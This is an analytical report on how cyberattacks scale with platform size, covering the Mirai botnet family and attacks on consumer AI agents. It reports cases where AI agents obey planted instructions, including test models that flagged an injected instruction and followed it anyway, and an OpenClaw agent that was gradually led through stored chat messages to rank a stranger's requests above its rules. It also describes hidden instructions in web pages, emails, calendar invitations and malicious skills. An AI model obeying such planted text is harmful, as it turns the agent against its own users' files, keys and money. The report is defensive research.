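Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and doubled about every 75 minutes early on. After 20 hours it had about 65,000 devices, compared with the more than 600 million it would have had at that rate. Through September it had between 200,000 and 300,000. In late November someone released a version that exploited a flaw in the remote-management feature of home routers, and the total jumped to 600,000. The German provider Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, and by the end of February only about 100,000 devices were infected. One Colombian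 network had gone from about 39,000 infected devices to fewer than 600.

The number of connected devices worldwide can't have changed enough in seven months to explain any of this. Infections also didn't match where the devices were. Before the outbreak, China had 22.5% of the devices offering the type of remote login that Mirai searched for, and Colombia had 1.7%. In September, China had 6.5% of the infections and Colombia had 14%. Relative to the number of such devices, Colombia had about 28 times as many infections as China.

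The researchers suggest this reflects which manufacturers sold in each region. Among infected devices that answered secure web requests, 36% were made by the camera maker Dahua and 27% by MultiTech. Among those that answered file-transfer requests, 38% were made by D-Link. But the researchers could identify only 31.5% of all responses, so each maker's share of the whole botnet is uncertain.

### Rivals for the same devices

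Mirai's creators published its source code at the end of September 2016, and other criminals were soon running their own versions. Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment, first published with Doerr in 2020, that measured the competition among these versions. For six weeks in early 2018, the researchers ran 7,500 decoy devices, which recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 infected hosts. Most versions include an identifying name in the login, which let the researchers distinguish 39 of them. A flaw in Mirai's random number generator also let them calculate when each device had become infected.

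The original Mirai, on 62,000 devices, was no longer the largest version. One called MIORI was on 75,000. Each day about 27,200 devices became infected and 26,800 became clean, so the total barely moved while the rivals' shares swung widely. About 88.5% of new infections were on devices that had been infected before. Griffioen and Doerr call the contest "largely a zero-sum game".

Much of the competition between botnets for a device happens after a restart, which clears the infection. Reinfection took 33 hours on average, but only an hour and a half when the same version of the malware returned, perhaps because its operators had kept the password. Larger botnets tended to reinfect devices sooner. The correlation between size and reinfection time was −0.5, so size explains about a quarter of the variation, not the half stated in the thesis.

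In the experiment, Griffioen and Doerr also found that each infection led to 1.0033 new ones on average. They conclude that Mirai would die out if its operators did not keep reinfecting devices from their own servers. That figure is weak evidence, because each infection is replaced by about one other whenever the total holds steady, including when a botnet spreads easily but has run out of new devices to infect. Their observation that thousands of devices sometimes caught one version almost at once is better evidence that operators were helping it spread.

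Rival botnets don't always target the same devices. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) compared Mirai's most popular descendants and found that they had very little in common. Botnets that exploit different flaws may each have different devices to infect.

### The vulnerable pool

This record suggests a simple model. Call the devices that attackers can both reach and break into the pool:

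pool = N × v × r

N is the number of connected devices, v is the fraction with a usable flaw, and r is the fraction of those that an attacker can reach. The pool of devices that can be infected is N × v × r. The number of infected devices is this pool multiplied by f, the fraction of it that is infected at any moment.

Suppose there are a billion devices, 2% have a flaw, attackers can reach 10% of those, and half the pool is infected.

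| Change | Devices | Pool | Infected | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 2 million | 1 million | – |
| A billion more devices, as weak as the old ones | 2 billion | 4 million | 2 million | 1 |
| A billion more devices, all secure | 2 billion | 2 million | 1 million | 0 |
| A billion more secure devices, and makers fix half the old flaws | 2 billion | 1 million | 500,000 | −1 |
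| No new devices, but attackers can reach 80% of the weak ones | 1 billion | 16 million | 8 million | undefined |

New devices raise infections only if they join the pool. A new way in can raise infections eightfold without anyone buying a device.

Attackers can also increase f by searching for devices faster, but only up to a point. In the 2018 experiment, routers stayed infected for about 12 hours before a restart. If the next infection takes 33 hours to arrive, a router is infected for 12 hours in every 45, or 27% of the time. If it takes an hour and a half, the router is infected 89% of the time. Since f can't exceed 100%, faster searching could have raised infections less than fourfold from the 27% level. More rival botnets would mostly divide the same devices into smaller groups.

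### Ten years of jumps

In a 2018 talk about Mirai, Antonakakis and colleagues put the number of connected devices in 2016 at 6 to 9 billion and cited a forecast of about 30 billion for 2020. Computerworld gave 8.4 billion for 2017. If there were 30 billion by 2026, the number grew three- to fivefold in ten years, or about 15% a year. Botnets grew much less steadily. The table gives the size of flood attacks in terabits per second (Tbps).

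| Period | Botnet | Infected devices | Largest flood reported around then | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Mirai | 200,000–300,000 | 0.6 Tbps | Automated guessing of factory passwords |
| November 2016 | Mirai | 600,000 | about 1 Tbps | A router flaw |
| Early 2018 | Mirai and its rivals | about 200,000 | – | Patching, and no major new way in |
| Winter 2024–25 | Eleven11bot | about 100,000 | 6 to 6.5 Tbps | More traffic from each device |
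| Mid-2025 | Aisuru | 1–4 million | 29.7 Tbps | New flaws in routers and video recorders |
| Late 2025 | Kimwolf | about 2 million | 31 to 33 Tbps | A way past the home router |
| June 2026 | More than 20 | 8–9 million a day | – | Kimwolf's method, now public |

The operators of Aisuru, a botnet of hijacked devices, kept finding new flaws in device software, according to Censys. Attackers can take over devices with less effort by compromising the company that supplies the software. In one operation, they took over more than 100,000 routers through the update server of the manufacturer TOTOLINK, according to Nokia's traffic-analysis unit, Deepfield (2026).

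Kimwolf depended on the growth of the proxy business. The television boxes it infected sit behind home routers, which normally block outside connections, so Mirai's random search could not have found them. But many of these boxes also run proxy software, which some makers install at the factory and some app developers are paid to include. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf's operators tricked proxy services into passing commands to devices on the user's home network. Many of those devices accept commands without a password through Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) puts the number of infected boxes at more than two million, and Nokia estimated 1.8 million.

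Nokia cites estimates that the proxy business grew from under $100 million a year to between $2 billion and $3 billion in five years, mainly because AI companies wanted home internet addresses from which to collect training data. That growth put proxy software into more homes, and a flaw in the software then let other attackers in. Nokia Deepfield now estimates that 100 to 200 million devices are exploitable, which it calls 100 to 200 times the earlier level. The actual increase in exploitable devices is smaller, because the earlier figure of roughly one million counts only the devices that older botnets had infected at their peak, not all the devices that attackers could have infected.

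BADBOX 2.0 is a case where the number of devices does matter. Criminals put this malware on cheap Android boxes and other gadgets, often before sale, and used the devices mainly for advertising fraud. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* reports more than a million infected devices, up from 74,000 in the original operation. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts the number at over ten million, all running Android without Google's certification. More than a third of the infected devices that HUMAN observed were in Brazil, where cheap uncertified devices are popular, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). When malware comes with the product, infections can rise with sales of that product, but not with sales of connected devices in general.

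How a botnet makes money also determines what it does. *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs, 2026) describes millions of television boxes that did nothing but relay traffic for four years, so a count of floods would have missed them. Researchers linked the botnet to NetNut, a commercial proxy seller.

### What happened after the takedowns

If botnets draw on a shared pool of devices, shutting one down should free its devices for the others. After American authorities disabled a large botnet in August 2025, other botnets took over devices within days, according to Nokia's *DDoS in 2025*. On 19 March 2026 an international operation seized the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, which together had infected more than three million devices (Apostol 2026, *4 Major Botnets Dismantled*). Kimwolf stopped operating, but Nokia reports that more than 20 smaller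 botnets took its place, and that the number of devices taking part in floods each day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million over the year to June.

Censys argues that Mirai's methods still work largely unchanged but that the number of potential targets has grown. That fits the pool model, but the new victims were behind home routers, where scans from outside can't see most devices. Censys's own count of Android Debug Bridge services open to the internet fell by a little over 500 after the March takedown, then returned to roughly its level of a year earlier. Over the same year, Nokia's daily count rose at least eightfold. Like those Android services, some AI agents are reachable from the internet because their owners left them that way.

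### More floods and bigger floods

Attack traffic seems to contradict the idea of a ceiling. Mirai's largest flood against the Krebs on Security website in 2016 reached 0.623 Tbps. By the end of 2025, Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* put the record at 31.4 Tbps, and a Nokia Deepfield list put it at 33 Tbps. This 50-fold rise, while the number of devices grew three- to fivefold, implies that b is between about 2.4 and 3.3.

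But the size of a flood depends on how much traffic each device sends as well as how many devices take part. If all of Mirai's 200,000 to 300,000 devices had joined the 2016 flood, each would have sent an average of two or three megabits per second. Eleven11bot's flood was ten times as large, at about 6 Tbps, but came from only 100,000 recorders, or about 60 megabits per second each. Nokia attributes the increase in traffic per device partly to faster home connections. The average connection speed of North American devices in botnets rose from 275 to 482 megabits per second in the year to mid-2025. Record floods are also a poor measure of growth, because a record can never fall and more floods mean more chances to break it.

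Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million floods aimed at network connections in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. But the number above 1 Tbps fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare suggests that the drop may reflect the takedowns early in the year. That explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because floods that large rose sixfold in the second quarter, just after the March operation.

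In the first half of 2026, 97% of the floods that Cloudflare blocked were below 500 megabits per second, a rate that one or two American homes could produce. The number of floods therefore depends mostly on how many people want to launch one, and hardly at all on how many devices attackers have. Akamai reports court allegations that Aisuru's operators sent more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf's only 25,000, though the two botnets were of broadly similar size. Part of that gap may be because Aisuru operated for longer. Command counts also overstate the number of attacks. The Mirai researchers logged 64,000 commands, which came to 15,194 separate attacks after they removed repeats. Counts of floods differ between observers, and many floods don't come from home devices. In 2020 and early 2021, most came from fewer than 50 hosting companies and regional providers, according to a Nokia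 study reported by Converge Digest.

For the device's owner, the attack that matters is the infection. Floods mostly harm someone else.

### The exponent depends on which devices count

Nokia counted about one million infected devices in mid-2025, 1.7 times Mirai's peak in 2016. If connected devices had roughly tripled by then, b for infections was below 0.5. Over the next year, the count rose more than eightfold while connected devices grew by perhaps 15%, so b was about 15. Over the whole decade, b is between 1.6 and 2.2. Different observers counted infected devices in different ways at the start and end of the decade, but the gap between 0.5 and 15 is far too large for that to explain.

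The total number of connected devices is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, and the number of exploitable devices should work better. If attackers keep the same fraction of exploitable devices infected, b is 1. b can't stay above 1 for long, because f has a ceiling. Infections can still grow a great deal before reaching that ceiling, since the eight or nine million devices that join floods each day are only 4% to 9% of the 100 to 200 million that Nokia Deepfield considers exploitable.

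Proxy sellers have a reason to keep their infected devices out of floods, since they may lose a valuable address after a conspicuous attack. Nokia also estimates that about 100 million home devices, or 4% of the world total, are already compromised in some way, according to ITPro's *Critical networks face unprecedented threat as DDoS attacks are getting shorter*. Counting all kinds of abuse, attackers may already control half or more of the devices they could compromise, and most of the remaining growth in floods could come from devices that are already infected.

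## Attacks on consumer AI agents so far

Just as only some connected devices are useful to a botnet, only some AI users have an agent that an attacker could turn against them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, but that total includes people who only ask a chatbot questions and read the answers. A planted instruction can mislead those people, but it can do much more damage to someone whose agent opens files, sends mail and runs programs.

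### How many people let an agent act

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can read files and run commands. Its growth is unusually well documented. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) measures that growth in GitHub stars, which users of the code-sharing site give to projects they like in order to bookmark them.

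| Date | OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger releases it as Clawdbot |
| 29 January 2026 | It takes the name OpenClaw and goes viral |
| 2 February | 60,000 stars |
| 24 February | 224,000 stars |
| 3 March | 250,829 stars |
| 24 March | 335,000 stars |
| Late April | Over 360,000 stars |

Stars measure interest, and people can star a project they never install. In March, new stars fell from about 6,600 a day to about 4,000, while traffic from Chinese internet addresses rose roughly 15-fold in a month. VPNCentral's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* reports more than 312,000 copies reachable from the internet, so there were probably at least hundreds of thousands of installs. Even five million users would be 0.4% of OpenAI's weekly users.

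AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, which can click and type for the user, and the agent modes in ordinary chatbots take no technical skill to set up and may well have more users than OpenClaw. The relevant user base is the people who turn these features on and give them access to their accounts, which is a smaller group than everyone who has the product.

### Instructions planted in web pages

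Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for instructions aimed at AI systems. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, then reviewed the results by hand.

Most of what remained was harmless or commercial. Some site owners had hidden jokes that asked AI assistants to change their tone, and others asked them to add context when summarising the page. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. A few sites tried to keep AI systems away, one by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions aimed to steal data or delete the files on the user's computer, but the researchers thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. They saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security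 researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the search on several monthly snapshots and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no counts, so the increase could have been, for example, from 25 pages to 33. Over the same three months OpenClaw, the best-known new agent, went from a weekend project to more than 200,000 GitHub stars, so malicious instructions grew much more slowly than it did.

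Khodayari and Acharya sorted the 15,387 instructions they confirmed by apparent purpose and counted each group. Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the AI system fail or produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems reusing content or personal details | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
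| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

About one in 124,000 of the sample's Common Crawl pages had a planted instruction. At that rate, an agent that read 100 random pages a day would meet one about every three years. If the same proportions held, it would meet one meant to obtain data about once in 4,000 years. But real agents don't read pages at random, and a competent attacker would put instructions where agents are likely to go.

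Many of the instructions also predate the current generation of agents. Among the pages with instructions in the October 2025 snapshot, two-thirds of those that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already had them. The number of such pages at the same addresses therefore grew at most 1.7-fold, from at least 5,672 in October 2024 to 9,676 a year later. Most of the instructions targeted crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web content in bulk, which explains why so many try to spoil the output or forbid reuse.

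The researchers then tested 100 of the instructions on 13 language models. They gave each model the page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models obeyed most often, in 8% of runs where they received the page as plain text. Commercial models such as GPT obeyed in five of 800 runs. In six runs the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The test could not measure theft because the models had no files or accounts to misuse.

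Both searches probably missed the most dangerous attacks. They relied on known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. An attacker who controls a website can also show the instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents, so an archive saves a clean page.

Confirmed criminal cases on the web are few. Check Point Research cites an investigation that verified ten planted instructions aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing keys to paid AI services. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) describes more hidden instructions for agents in July. Ordinary companies have been at least as active. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft found 50 cases of instructions hidden by 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" links. One click made the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source, which could bias its recommendations long afterwards.

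### Email, documents and calendars

Check Point also reported in its July 2026 summary that long malicious prompts had risen about fivefold as a share of all prompts between March and May, to nearly 1%, while detections of short ones stayed about the same. The company takes this as a sign of indirect prompt injection, because a long prompt is more likely to contain a web page, a document or the output of another program.

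That is an inference from prompt length, and Check Point also says that ordinary prompts grew longer as more organisations adopted agents. Suppose the malicious share of long prompts stays at 2% while long prompts grow from 10% to 50% of all prompts. The malicious share of all prompts then rises fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%. A shift that large in two months is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. The figures also cover organisations rather than home users and don't show how many attempts succeeded. Check Point sells the products that detect these attempts.

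Criminals can now buy tools for attacking AI assistants. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes subscriptions from about $150 a month that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. One method uses white text on a white background, which a person doesn't notice but an AI mail assistant may read. A calendar invitation requires even less action from the victim, because some calendars add it automatically and an assistant may then read it while summarising the day.

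Proofpoint had not seen anyone use these methods regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. That fits the model of the work-averse attacker, who puts off developing a new attack while the old one still makes money. Criminals pay several times as much to rent a Mac infostealer, so price is not what keeps them from prompt injection. They must expect to earn less from it, either because it seldom works or because they have no good way to make money from a deceived agent.

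By May, there were still few known victims. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported a handful of confirmed cases, although Darktrace sells email protection and has an incentive to stress the threat. Six months later, Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) still added no evidence of widespread use to Proofpoint's findings. Some phishing emails contained invisible instructions in 2026, but Check Point Research reports that they targeted the AI filter that decides whether a message reaches the inbox, and the victim was still a person who clicked on a link.

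Researchers have gone much further in tests, showing what attackers could do. One team used a single malicious calendar invitation to make Comet give up a user's saved passwords. Another led an AI browser through an entire phishing scam in under four minutes with no human involved.

### How attackers reached ClawHub

Criminals have done the most damage through agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with programs, that an agent loads when it needs them. The user approves a skill once, and it then keeps its access to files, programs and the network without further approval (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products now accept it.

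OpenClaw's official catalogue of skills, ClawHub, opened in January 2026. Anyone could publish there with a GitHub account at least a week old. Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, from a Chinese antivirus company, reconstructs what happened next:

- 27 January: the first malicious skill appears, posing as a bot for betting on a prediction market.
- 28 and 29 January: three more follow.
- 31 January: seven accounts publish 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.
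- 1 February: the security company Koi reveals the campaign and names it ClawHavoc.
- 3 February: OpenClaw's developers announce that they have removed the skills by hand.

The first malicious skill appeared nine weeks after OpenClaw's release, two days before it went viral, and a flood of them followed two days after it did. If the rule that accounts must be at least a week old was already in force, the accounts behind the flood existed by 24 January, when few people had heard of OpenClaw. The attackers either saw the opportunity early or, more likely, keep a stock of old accounts. Either way, they moved much faster than the criminals who left the Mac alone for years, even though OpenClaw had a tiny fraction of the Mac's users.

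The attackers could move quickly because they needed almost nothing new. Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then in the catalogue and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from the same campaign. A typical malicious skill had long, professional-looking documentation, which Antiy suspects an AI system wrote. In its requirements section, the attackers asked the reader to install a helper program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't open. Mac users got a command to paste into Terminal, which installed Atomic macOS Stealer. Criminals were already using both the pasted-command trick and this program against Mac owners, and Koi says the program rents for $500 to $1,000 a month.

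Most of these skills used the agent's popularity to reach people, as fake AI browser extensions had done, and did not have to fool an AI model. Only six worked differently. Two of them worked as advertised but hid code that let the attacker control the computer, and one posed as a weather tool while copying the file that held the user's keys for AI services.

The disguises suggest that attackers cared about the value of each victim. About 130 of the skills were presented as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers. Antiy adds that many early OpenClaw users were engineers and programmers, whose computers often hold keys to company systems and cloud accounts. Such people are careful with email attachments but used to installing extra components to make an AI tool work. Another 29 skills had misspelled versions of the catalogue's name, to catch people who mistyped it.

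### Counting the malicious skills

Estimates of the number of malicious OpenClaw skills differ widely. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gave more than 230 for the six days to 1 February, across ClawHub and GitHub. Antiy searched ClawHub's history, including packages the developers had already removed, and found 1,184 from 12 accounts. Two of those accounts published 90% of them, one with 677 and the other with 390. By comparison, the busiest publisher of malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store accounted for a tenth of the malicious extensions there. Koi kept scanning as ClawHub's catalogue grew and announced 824 malicious skills on 16 February.

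Antiy's total of 1,184 malicious skills dates from 5 February, 11 days before Koi's 824, though later accounts often put Antiy's last, as if the count had kept rising. The table lists the counts by date. Antiy reports that 3,498 skills were left after the clean-up. Adding back the malicious ones that had been removed gives a catalogue of about 4,600 before it.

| Date | Counted by | Malicious skills | All skills | Share |
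|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | about 4,600 | 26% |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | over 10,700 | 7.7% |

Between Koi's two counts, malicious skills rose 2.4-fold and the catalogue 3.7-fold. The exponent is therefore

b = ln(824/341) / ln(10,700/2,857) = 0.88/1.32 ≈ 0.67

Taken at face value, this means that attacks grew more slowly than the platform and the average skill became safer. But small changes in the method change the answer completely:

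| Method | b |
|---|---|
| Koi's two counts, with the catalogue as N | 0.67 |
| The same, if the 824 includes the 341 that had already gone | 0.26 |
| Koi's two counts, with GitHub stars as N | about 0.9 |
| From Koi's first count to Antiy's | 2.6 |
| From Antiy's count to Koi's second | −0.4 |

The third row assumes that stars rose steadily between 2 and 24 February, which gives about 164,000 on the 16th. The table includes this row because the size of the catalogue does not measure the number of OpenClaw users, which is unknown for those two weeks. A few people can triple a catalogue by uploading thousands of skills that nobody installs. The last two rows compare two companies with different methods, so they mostly measure the difference between the companies.

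Two weeks would be too short to estimate the exponent reliably, even with perfect counts. The developers removed hundreds of skills in the middle of the period, and two accounts had published nearly all of them, so the estimate depends heavily on what those two accounts did that month.

The share of malicious skills is more useful than the exponent. Koi's first figure was 12%, and Bitdefender found about 17% in the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Google detected malware in nearly 10% of the extensions submitted to the Chrome Web Store over three years, so ClawHub may not have attracted an unusual proportion of criminals. But Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes, whereas malware on ClawHub stayed up until outsiders complained.

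Nearly all the counts of malicious examples come from companies with something to sell. Koi announced its own free scanner along with its findings, and Antiy recommended its antivirus software. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which lists Koi's product among its own, so it isn't independent of Koi. The examples are well documented, but each company decided for itself what to count as malicious.

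### After the clean-up

OpenClaw's developers first added a button for reporting skills, and the catalogue automatically hid any skill that three or more people had reported. Later in February they began sending skills to VirusTotal and to a checker called ClawScan. In June they announced that the chip company NVIDIA would help with screening.

Criminals adapted to these checks. Unit 42 studied the catalogue from February to May and found five malicious skills that the checks had not blocked. Two delivered Mac infostealers, and their publisher used the same fake requirement as ClawHavoc, months after Koi described it. One of those skills had passed the automatic audit. The maker of a third added 22 megabytes of filler to a text file, because many scanners skip very large files.

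The other two could not have worked without agents. The first offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, and made the agent recommend products through links that paid the skill's publisher. The publisher could change the list of products at any time after installation. The second had agents put their users' cryptocurrency into a shared pool for launching a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Outsiders might mistake the agents' purchases for real demand and push the price up, letting the operator sell at a profit. OpenClaw banned the publishers and deleted all five skills.

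Five is far fewer than several hundred, and the old kind of mass upload seems to have stopped working. But Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its five examples can't be used to calculate a rate.

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) covers the catalogue in April, when it had grown to about 50,000 skills from 15,427 developers, though the article's percentages imply a total nearer 40,000. One account had published 955 skills in three months. Tencent also found a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks even though it fetched code from a stranger's server and ran it. The documentation gave an innocent explanation for each step, and only the combination was dangerous. The article, which promotes Tencent's own scanner, gives no total for malicious skills, so it can't extend the series from February.

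Li, Wu and colleagues cite a January study of 42,447 skills, of which 26.1% had at least one security weakness. A weakness is a mistake that an attacker might exploit, and most people who make one are honest, so this is not a count of malicious skills. ClawHub had fewer than 3,000 skills at the time, so most of the 42,447 must have come from elsewhere.

The same researchers compare skills with an earlier add-on, ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication, and the plugin's code ran on its maker's server, so it could not read files on the user's computer. Skills have neither protection by default. These protections could explain why there were few known attacks through plugins, but low use could explain it just as well, since plugins never became popular and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

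In July 2026, a much larger campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, according to Li, Wu and colleagues. It stole login keys and cloud passwords from developers' computers and from the automated systems that build software. Those systems can reinstall the same package every time they run, so far fewer than 1.7 million people may have been affected. Most victims were probably professionals, not consumers. Still, if the figure is roughly right, the decline suggested by how little Unit 42 found didn't extend to skills in general.

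### Agents open to the internet

An OpenClaw installation can accept commands from strangers if its owner sets it up carelessly, like a home camera with a factory password. Check Point Research reports thousands of control panels that attackers could find and take over. VPNCentral gives a far higher figure, more than 312,000, perhaps because it counts every copy that answered a scan, including those that would have denied a stranger access.

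VPNCentral also says that attackers hit more than 30,000 installations, about one in ten of those exposed, but doesn't explain what counts as a hit. Its article reports other people's findings, and the site earns commission from product links. If these figures count internet addresses, they are probably too high, as address counts were for Mirai.

Agents that weren't exposed could also be at risk. A flaw in early versions of OpenClaw let an attacker take control after the user opened a malicious link. The developers fixed it in the 29 January version, released the day OpenClaw got its present name, so most people who joined during the rush should have received a safe version. Early users who never updated remained at risk.

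Attackers look for AI systems to break into. Check Point Research cites about 91,000 attack sessions against AI installations in one quarter, or roughly 1,000 a day. The count includes company servers as well as personal agents, and a session may be only a quick check for a way in.

An attacker who can talk to an agent may need only patience to take control of it. In another test, Check Point's researchers sent an OpenClaw agent a series of ordinary messages on the chat service Discord. The agent stored them in its long-term memory and gradually began to rank the sender's requests above its own rules. It then ran a fake update that gave the researchers control of the computer, although it had refused the same command at the start. Nobody has reported criminals doing this to a consumer.

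Other criminals use the agents' fame to lure victims. Intel 471, a company that tracks online crime, found a fake OpenClaw download site spreading malware by 4 February. It also found an advertisement on X for a malicious "AI agent"; the advertisement had more than a million views within about a week. OX Security describes a phishing campaign that targeted OpenClaw users' cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers' account disappeared within hours, and the company knew of no victims. These attacks follow popularity closely, but people can fall for them without running an agent.

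### What users have lost

Tencent gives the only overall figure for money lost in ClawHavoc. It says users installed the malicious skills 247,693 times and lost $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but gives no source for either number.

The number of installations is at least plausible. Tencent's total averages 209 for each of the 1,184 skills, which is close to Antiy's figure of 238 downloads each for 60 malicious skills still available on 5 February (14,285 in total). But downloads are a weak measure of victims, because a person who downloaded one of these skills usually still had to install the fake helper program. The download counter was also unreliable. In March, the security company Silverfort showed that anyone could raise a skill's count without logging in. Its researchers pushed a test skill to the top of the rankings this way, and found that agents choosing skills for themselves preferred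 the most downloaded ones.

If Tencent's numbers are right, the thieves took about $9 per installation. About 110 installations would then cover a month's rent on the infostealer at its top price of $1,000. Even if the thieves took a tenth as much, 1,100 installations would be enough, and five typical malicious skills would have supplied that many. By comparison, an infected computer once sold for 10 to 18 cents. High profit per victim would then explain why criminals attacked a platform that may have had only tens of thousands of users.

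The $2.3 million figure is less certain than the number of installations. It covers only cryptocurrency and leaves out stolen passwords, which criminals may use or sell months later. Losses would also be hard to measure, because a victim who finds an empty wallet or an unfamiliar payment may never connect it with a skill installed weeks before. Police and banks are likely to record the loss as ordinary theft or fraud, so counts of attacks on AI could miss it, and consumer losses through agents could be several times larger than anyone has reported.

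## What the earlier platforms predict for agents

The five older platforms gave widely scattered values of b, the exponent that links attacks to the number of users, and very few dates for when mass attacks began.

| Platform | Measure | Range of b | Delay from wide adoption to first mass attack | What broke the link with user numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | Attacks, detections and new malware variants | below 1 to at least 3.5 | about 8 years, from the first predictions (2004) to Flashback (2012) | Missing criminal tools, a late patch, new ways of making money |
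| Websites | Hacked sites by CMS, abuse by hosting provider | 0.7 to 1.8 | no date | Plugins with install bases of their own, differences in who runs each system |
| App stores | Blocked attacks by year, threats by operating system, unwanted installs by store | −2.8 to 14 by year; 4.2 for Android against iOS; 0.7 to 0.9 between stores | no date | Store review, a few large gangs, changes in counting |
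| Browser extensions | Malicious extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores | below 0 to above 1 | no date | Buying or hijacking popular extensions, slow removal |
| Home devices | Infected devices | below 0.5 to about 15; 1.6 to 2.2 over ten years | no date, but billions of devices were online before Mirai (2016) | New ways in, patches, takedowns |

The extreme values of b mostly come from comparing one year with the next, when user numbers barely move, or from comparing systems with very different defences, such as Android and iOS. The values are much closer together where one observer compared similar rivals over the same period: 0.87 to 1.07 for hosting providers, 0.80 to 0.91 for WordPress against Joomla, and 0.69 to 0.88 for app stores. A forecaster could reasonably start with a b of about 1, or slightly less, and expect most of the error to come from k, which covers defences, profits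 and costs. But these comparisons only show how attacks divide among rivals at one moment, and a platform that triples in a year may not follow the same exponent.

Among the earlier platforms, only the Mac's delay between adoption and attacks can be dated at both ends, and its starting date is a judgement because the Mac's market share was small throughout. Malicious skills flooded OpenClaw two days after it went viral. The attackers could rent existing malware and use a familiar trick, whereas criminals who wanted to attack Macs in 2004 had to write their own tools. If the delay depends on how much new work an attack needs, criminals will quickly reuse old tricks on agent users but take much longer to build a business on planted instructions.

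### How far agents resemble the older platforms

Agent skills are the closest match to add-ons on the earlier platforms. Like browser extensions and WordPress plugins, they come from strangers and run with wide permissions, and users rarely inspect what they have installed. In the first count of malicious skills on ClawHub, their share was also close to that of malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store.

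Attackers can scan the internet for agents that accept commands from it, as they can for home routers and cameras. The number of exposed and badly configured agents should therefore predict break-ins better than the total number of agents.

None of the earlier platforms closely matches an agent that reads a stranger's email and then acts on it. A browser shows a hostile page to a person, who still has to fall for it, whereas an agent may carry out the page's instructions by itself. Agents can also give a thief more than most older targets did, because they may hold passwords, payment details and keys to other services. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint said in April 2026 that the more an AI system is allowed to do, the more harm a planted instruction can cause. Its researchers also found the same wording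 on several unrelated websites, which they took as a sign of organised tools.

Most agents run on models from a handful of companies, so the monoculture argument applies to them. Suppose attackers write 100 different instructions, and each has a 2% chance of working against a model that half of all agents use. On average, 98 fail and two each work against half of the agents that read them. The average success rate is low in this example, but the harm comes in outbreaks, as it did with Windows worms.

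Concentration also helps the defender, because a company that runs the agent on its own servers can repair every user's copy at once. Gavish describes how Google does this for the AI features in Gmail and Docs. A central system sets the rules for which tools the AI may use together, which links it may show and when it must ask the user for permission. Engineers can change those rules faster than they can retrain a model. By contrast, Apple's delay in fixing a Java flaw allowed Flashback to spread, and WannaCry spread because so many people had not installed Microsoft's fix. People who run their own copy of OpenClaw get much less of this protection, since they have to install updates themselves.

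Attacks on agents are also less reliable, which favours the defender. A software exploit usually works every time on an unpatched machine, but a planted instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Even if it deceives the agent, the agent may botch the theft. Google gives this unreliability as one reason criminals used to ignore planted instructions, and expects the protection to weaken as agents get better at finishing tasks.

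### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

Similar software flaws did get fixed in the past. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared prompt injection with one of them, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

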